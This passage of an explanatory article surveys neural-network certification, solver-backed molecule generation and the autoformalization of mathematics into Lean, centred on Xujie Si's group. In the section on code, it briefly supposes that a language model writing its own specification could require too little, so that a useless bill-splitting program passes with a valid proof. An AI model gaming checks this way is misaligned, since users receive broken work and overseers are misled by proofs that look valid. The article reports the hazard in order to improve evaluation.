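Si's University of Toronto page makes a stronger claim, that the proofs certify predictions over "nearly the entire input space". The papers mostly measure coverage of test images, which are a tiny part of that space, since most possible arrangements of MNIST's pixels look like static. The 2024 paper measures a region of input space directly for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In one slice of the inputs for which the network advises a weak left turn, the best pattern covered 32% of the region, compared with 4% for balls around three known points.

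Network size is the other limit. The MNIST networks have between about 1,000 and 1,500 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has 2,568. For VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns for the 8,192 neurons in its later layers. In tests, these patterns rejected every adversarial example the researchers generated, but no solver could handle the proof. Because language models are far larger, Si's group checks their outputs instead.

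Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, point to a different weakness of activation patterns. Their tool, SpecTRA, derives specifications from the older algorithms that a network is meant to replace. One of its rules for video streaming requires the network to choose one of the two lowest picture qualities when the buffer holds four to five seconds of video and recent downloads have been slow. Chaudhary and colleagues note that such rules can apply to other networks and that people can check them against their knowledge of the field. An activation pattern belongs to one network, and an engineer can't tell from a list of 491 neurons whether it is a sensible definition of a 1.

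This objection seems right, and SpecTRA shows why readable rules matter. The largest of three streaming networks provably satisfied only one of its 30 rules and violated 28. But SpecTRA needs a trusted older algorithm to learn from, and none exists for recognising handwriting. The 2024 paper on minimal patterns partly anticipates this problem, arguing that smaller patterns should be easier to translate into rules people can understand, but it leaves the translation to future work.

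### Readable rules and guarantees by design

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) produces readable rules for graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. For each node in a graph, it records the shape of the node's surroundings and whether a few informative values inside the network are above a threshold. Decision trees then combine these observations into rules and link them to visible features. In a small example, the rule assigns a graph to class 1 if some node has exactly two connections.

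On a dataset about whether molecules cause mutations, the rules gave the same answer as the network for 81% of test molecules, compared with 66% for GraphTrail, an earlier method. These are test results and don't prove how often the rules will match the network on other molecules.

A guarantee is easier to get when people can write down some of the requirements in advance. Chemists can specify how many bonds a carbon atom may have, even though they can't fully specify a promising drug. *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, to appear at NeurIPS 2026) describes a molecule generator that uses such partial specifications. A network learns from known molecules and proposes a set of fragments, with suggestions for how to join them. The solver Z3 then selects which atoms to merge.

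Z3 treats the chemical rules as absolute. Merged atoms must be the same element, no atom may have too many bonds, and the molecule must be in one piece. A user can add rules such as "include exactly one of these two groups" or "if this ring is present, leave out that group" without retraining the network. The network's suggestions are preferences, which Z3 follows where the rules allow. If Z3 finds a solution, that solution certifies that the molecule obeys the rules. If no solution exists, Z3 can identify a set of rules that conflict for the proposed fragments.

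Geng and colleagues tested the generator on 13 tasks with logical rules inspired by drug discovery. In four of them, no molecule in the training data satisfied the rules. The generator succeeded in 64% to 86% of attempts on these four and in at least 96% on the other nine. When it failed, it produced no molecule, so the failures don't break the guarantee. Two purely neural generators, MoLeR and GenMol, found no valid answer to any of the four hardest tasks in a million attempts each. But neither can take logical rules directly, so the researchers generated molecules with them and discarded those that broke the rules.

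The network's suggestions about which fragments to join still matter. In a test that removed them and also let Z3 leave molecules in separate pieces, a score for how closely the molecules resemble real ones fell from 86 to 49 out of 100. Without extra user rules, Z3 took a median of 15 milliseconds per molecule.

The guarantee covers only the encoded rules. The built-in chemistry rules are about as strict as the standard checks in RDKit, a common chemistry program, and treat molecules as flat diagrams. Satisfying them doesn't establish that a molecule would be stable, safe or useful as a drug. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that chemists' intuitions are often too vague to turn into hard rules without losing something.

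ProML, short for "Proof-Carrying Machine Learning Models", is Si's project with Caterina Urban. The name recalls proof-carrying code, an older idea in which a supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. The project has supported work on LogicXGNN, whose rules don't yet come with proofs.

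## Checking what language models produce

A proof about an activation pattern covers every input that follows the pattern. Obtaining such proofs for large language models is impractical for Si's group, so it checks the models' answers one at a time. This method loses the general guarantee, but it doesn't require access to the models' neurons, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

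Language models mostly answer in ordinary language, which a solver can't check. *Autoformalization* automatically translates ordinary mathematical or technical language into a formal language that a machine can check. Si's group mainly uses Lean, which is a *proof assistant*. People or programs write definitions and proofs in a proof assistant, and a small trusted core, called the kernel, checks every step.

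Take the statement "if x is a real number and x² = 2, then x⁴ = 4". Here are two translations into Lean, with the proofs left out:

```
theorem correct (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 = 2) : x^4 = 4
theorem wrong   (x : ℤ) (h : x^2 = 2) : x^4 = 4
```

Here ℝ means the real numbers, ℤ means the integers, and h names the assumption. Both versions compile, and Lean will accept proofs of both. But no integer squares to 2, so the second theorem's assumption is never true, and the theorem would still be provable if the final 4 were a 5. A translation is *faithful* if it means what the original meant. Lean can't check this because it has only the formal version.

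### Euclid's diagrams

*Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Si co-wrote, deals with a subject in which faithfulness is unusually easy to test. The subject is difficult in another way, because many of Euclid's proofs depend on pictures.

In his first proposition, Euclid builds an equilateral triangle on a line segment from a to b. He draws one circle centred on a through b and another centred on b through a, and uses a point where they cross as the third corner. He never proves that the circles cross. This is obvious from the diagram, but a proof assistant will reject the step. Earlier formal versions of Euclid spelled out every step of this kind and became much longer than his text. A language model translating Euclid into such a version would have to invent steps that aren't in the text.

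Murphy and colleagues avoided this with a formal system called E, which philosophers had developed to describe Euclid's use of diagrams. Some of E's rules create new objects, such as the point where two circles meet, while others only derive facts about objects already in the figure, such as whether two circles cross. Murphy and colleagues treat a fact as obvious if it follows without creating anything new, and leave those facts to an SMT solver. For the first proposition, the solver receives everything known about the two circles and the claim that they do not cross. It shows that these can't all be true, so the circles must cross. The language model therefore has to translate only the steps Euclid wrote down.

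The researchers used this system to formalize all 48 propositions in Book I of the *Elements*, staying close to Euclid's proofs. Lean can't fully certify the solver's results, so a reader has to trust the solver as well. On his homepage, Si writes that the project uncovered corner cases that Euclid missed. In the paper, however, the researchers report several small gaps and call only one omission questionable, in Proposition 24, where Euclid proves a simple case and leaves out a harder one.

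The solver also tests translations. A checker called E3 takes a model's version of a theorem and a reference version written by a person, and tries to prove each from the other. It separately looks for contradictions in the model's version, because a contradictory statement implies everything. E3 also has to limit how much reasoning it allows, because any two theorems are equivalent in the loose sense that both follow from the axioms. It relies almost entirely on the rules for obvious facts, so it accepts two statements as equivalent only if proving each from the other takes little reasoning.

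Murphy and colleagues inspected 86 translations by hand to see how well this worked. All 16 that E3 had accepted were correct. Three of the 70 it had rejected were also correct, so it missed about 16% of the 19 correct translations. Across all their experiments, they found one translation that was provably equivalent to the reference but that a person probably wouldn't call faithful.

The resulting benchmark, LeanEuclid, has 173 theorems with proofs: the 48 from Euclid and 125 easier problems from a dataset called UniGeo. Its first scores, from January 2024, are now out of date. After seeing five examples, GPT-4 translated 18.9% of the statements correctly, and a version that could also read the diagrams translated 21.0%. For proofs, the figures were 18.8% and 23.1%. Of 67 rejected translations, 31 were weaker than the original theorem, so proving them would not have proved what Euclid claimed.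 By August 2026, *MechGeo* (2026) had presented formal statements and Lean-checked proofs for 44 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Dividing the work of a proof

Once a statement is in Lean, someone or something still has to prove it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, divided this work between a language model and symbolic tools. One of their examples asks for a proof that, if a, b and c are positive and a² + b² + c² = 1, then

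1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2) ≤ 1/(6ab+c²) + 1/(6bc+a²) + 1/(6ca+b²)

Their system, LIPS, uses two kinds of step. One, *scaling*, replaces part of the inequality with a bound from a known lemma. Since a² + b² is at least 2ab, the term 6ab is at most 3a² + 3b². Substituting bounds like this throughout the right-hand side makes the denominators larger and the fractions smaller, so the original inequality follows if the new one is true. But the new one may be false. This lemma can be applied to the example in 162 ways, only six of which leave a true inequality. Because the number is finite, LIPS can list every option and use solvers to look for counterexamples. It saves each counterexample and tries it first on later candidates, much as Code2Inv did with loop invariants.

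*Rewriting* changes the form of an inequality without changing whether it is true. After the scaling step, one denominator is 3a² + 3b² + c². The three squares add up to 1, so this equals 3 − 2c². A program can't list all such rewrites because there are infinitely many, so LIPS asks a language model for promising ones. Here the result is

1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2) ≤ 1/(3−2a²) + 1/(3−2b²) + 1/(3−2c²)

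Each variable now has its own pair of terms, and the rest is routine. With x = a², the difference 1/(3−2x) − 1/(x+2) is at least (27/49)(x − 1/3) for x between 0 and 1. The same bound holds for b² and c², and the three bounds add up to zero because the squares add up to 1. LIPS has this straight-line technique built in.

Many possible next steps accumulate during a proof. LIPS uses simple formulas to discard the unpromising ones, keeps ten, and has the language model rank them. Lean checks the finished proof.

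With 90 minutes per problem, LIPS proved 76.3% of 161 competition-level inequalities. The best purely symbolic approach, a combination of several solvers, solved 59.0% and gave only a verdict, without a proof a person could follow. A search method guided by neural networks solved 8.6%. But LIPS depended on 96 scaling steps and 16 rewriting steps that the researchers designed by hand, and it proved fewer inequalities when they removed some of the scaling steps.

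DreamProver, from Si's group, automates some of this preparation. According to the abstract on his Mila profile, it alternates between a "wake" stage, in which it tries to prove theorems and proposes new lemmas, and a "sleep" stage, in which it merges and generalises those lemmas into a compact library.

General-purpose models have since reduced the need for hand-built steps. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that work on different parts of a Lean proof while a coordinator revises the overall plan. The system solved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university competition, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its agents still look for counterexamples to doubtful lemmas, and Lean still makes the final check. The separation between proposing and checking has therefore lasted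 better than LIPS's particular division of labour.

### From single statements to whole theories

LeanEuclid and LIPS both start with the definitions they need, because people had already defined circles and real numbers in Lean. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026), a position paper that Si co-wrote, argues that real projects rarely start this way. Before anyone can state an advanced theorem in Lean, they need the axioms, definitions and lemmas behind it. The paper therefore calls for translating complete theories into structured libraries, including the connections between their parts.

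Lean's community library, Mathlib, had 1.9 million lines as of 2025 but still has large gaps. Min and colleagues point out that in fields without such library support, the main work is building the missing theory. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) rated 207 recent papers from that journal by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. Mathlib had all the necessary definitions for only 40 of them, and another 30 relied on definitions that would take a major research project to formalize.

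Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, tried the whole-theory approach on a textbook by Jean Gallier. Si supervised the project jointly with Ziyang Li of Johns Hopkins University. AI agents did most of the translation. Human experts spent about six person-months reviewing it and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems. The result, LCS-Bench, covers 327 items from the book in more than 85,000 lines of Lean. The paper reports proofs for 86% of the theorems and lemmas, but elsewhere counts only 81 of 145 as fully machine-checked. The lower figure probably excludes proofs that rely on something still unproved.

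One of the agents' mistakes shows why theories are harder than separate statements. In logic, a proof that some object y has a property can establish that everything has it, but only if y is arbitrary. A proof that assumes y is even, for example, can't establish that every number is even. Gallier's definition states this condition at the end, and an agent left it out. Lean accepted the faulty rule because it was well formed. Later proofs that depended on the rule kept failing, and the agent couldn't determine whether they were difficult or the definition was wrong. In such cases, a human expert traces the dependencies back to the missing condition.

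Feng and colleagues then gave models one textbook item at a time, along with the formal definitions it needed. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, translated 20.3% of the items correctly. When models had to translate a whole subsection, every model's score fell below 10%. Most of the failed translations that compiled had the right form but the wrong meaning. The 20.3% figure probably underestimates the models' ability, because the automatic checker compares each answer with a single reference and can reject a valid alternative. The models tested were also older than the best available by late 2026. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) introduces a similar test, ReuseBench, which covers eight mathematical theories and starts each from its basic definitions.

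Agents whose work is repeatedly reviewed have achieved far more than these scores suggest. For example, *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used agents to formalize major parts of the classification of finite simple groups in seven months, producing more than 994,000 lines of Lean. The classification identifies the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which is spread over hundreds of papers and books. Formalizing it required reconciling sources that defined the same object differently and correcting errors in them. In a pilot test, only six of ten translations were correct before review.

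To trust the main theorem of a complete formal theory, people need to check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean has checked the proofs. But if one of those definitions is wrong, even a valid proof may not establish the intended theorem.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

This is why Si treats faithfulness as the central open problem. The missing condition in LCS-Bench was found because later proofs failed, but a mistake in a standalone statement may go unnoticed. In *Ground False*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper, Si's group audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a widely used collection of undergraduate mathematics, and found that 104 were false. Another 100 were not false but failed to match the original, so 204 statements, or 56%, were unfaithful. In six other benchmarks, the unfaithful share ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. The count of false statements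 is more certain than the count of unfaithful ones, because a disproof settles whether a statement is false, while experts can disagree about whether it is faithful.

A sound prover can't prove a false statement, so false statements in a benchmark lower the highest score any system can reach. In translation tests, a model can lose marks for a correct translation when the reference is wrong, or gain them by making the same mistake as the reference.

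Other researchers have found similar problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports that the formal and English versions disagreed for more than half of the problems in a popular benchmark of competition problems. After the researchers corrected the mismatches, the best success rate for translating and then proving a problem rose from 40% to 70%. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace some errors to Lean's arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and anything divided by zero is zero. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, including different versions of the same problem. Only 398 warnings came with machine-checkable evidence of a defect. A person has to decide which of the rest are real, as with a static analyser's alarms.

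Even careful experts make these mistakes. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026. One statement can need several corrections, so this is not an error rate. Browning and colleagues wrote their own 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. The audits also found missing assumptions, nearly all trivial, in seven of the published papers.

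Si's plan to use translation as a check on language models faces a further difficulty. If the original answer is wrong, a faithful translation has to preserve the error so that Lean can expose it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* by making valid steps of mathematical reasoning invalid. They gave the altered steps to eight translation systems and then looked for Lean proofs of the results. One problem involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, a model trained for translation, correctly made x a real number in the valid version but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the invalid conclusion became provable.

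Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". All four specialised translators did it often, and those that handled correct reasoning best were also the most prone to it. General-purpose models did it much less. For Si's purposes, silent correction is worse than a translation that fails to compile, because a wrong answer ends up with a valid proof.

The group's grant from the AI for Math Fund is for reliable equivalence checking, which E3 does for geometry. E3 worked because plane geometry has a small set of rules that solvers handle well, whereas testing logical equivalence is generally intractable. A better checker would make benchmark scores more trustworthy, but it can only compare one formal statement with another, and a new answer from a language model has no reference translation. The checker could instead compare several independent translations of the same sentence. A disagreement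 would reveal a problem, but agreement would be weaker evidence because all the translations might share a mistake.

### Code and conversations

Software specifications raise the same problem. Li, Shui and colleagues' MAESTRO system solved 76 of the 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a benchmark for verified software, but it works towards a specification fixed in advance. VerifyThisBench, which Si's group will present at NeurIPS 2026, requires models to write the code, the specification and the proof together. A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by requiring too little. For a program that splits a restaurant bill, it could require only that no share be negative. Code that charged everyone nothing would then pass with a valid proof. To evaluate such an answer properly, someone has to compare the specification with the original request.

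Some tasks, such as helping a customer whose phone has lost its connection, are hard to specify. Earlier benchmarks for conversational agents let only the agent use tools, while a simulated user answered questions. In τ²-Bench, both the agent and the user can change a shared world. During a technical-support call, for example, the agent might correct an account setting while the user restarts the phone. The agent has to guide the user's actions as well as choose its own. Success on sample conversations provides evidence about an agent's behaviour but does not guarantee it. According to Si's University of Toronto page, OpenAI adopted τ²-Bench in August 2025 to evaluate GPT-5.
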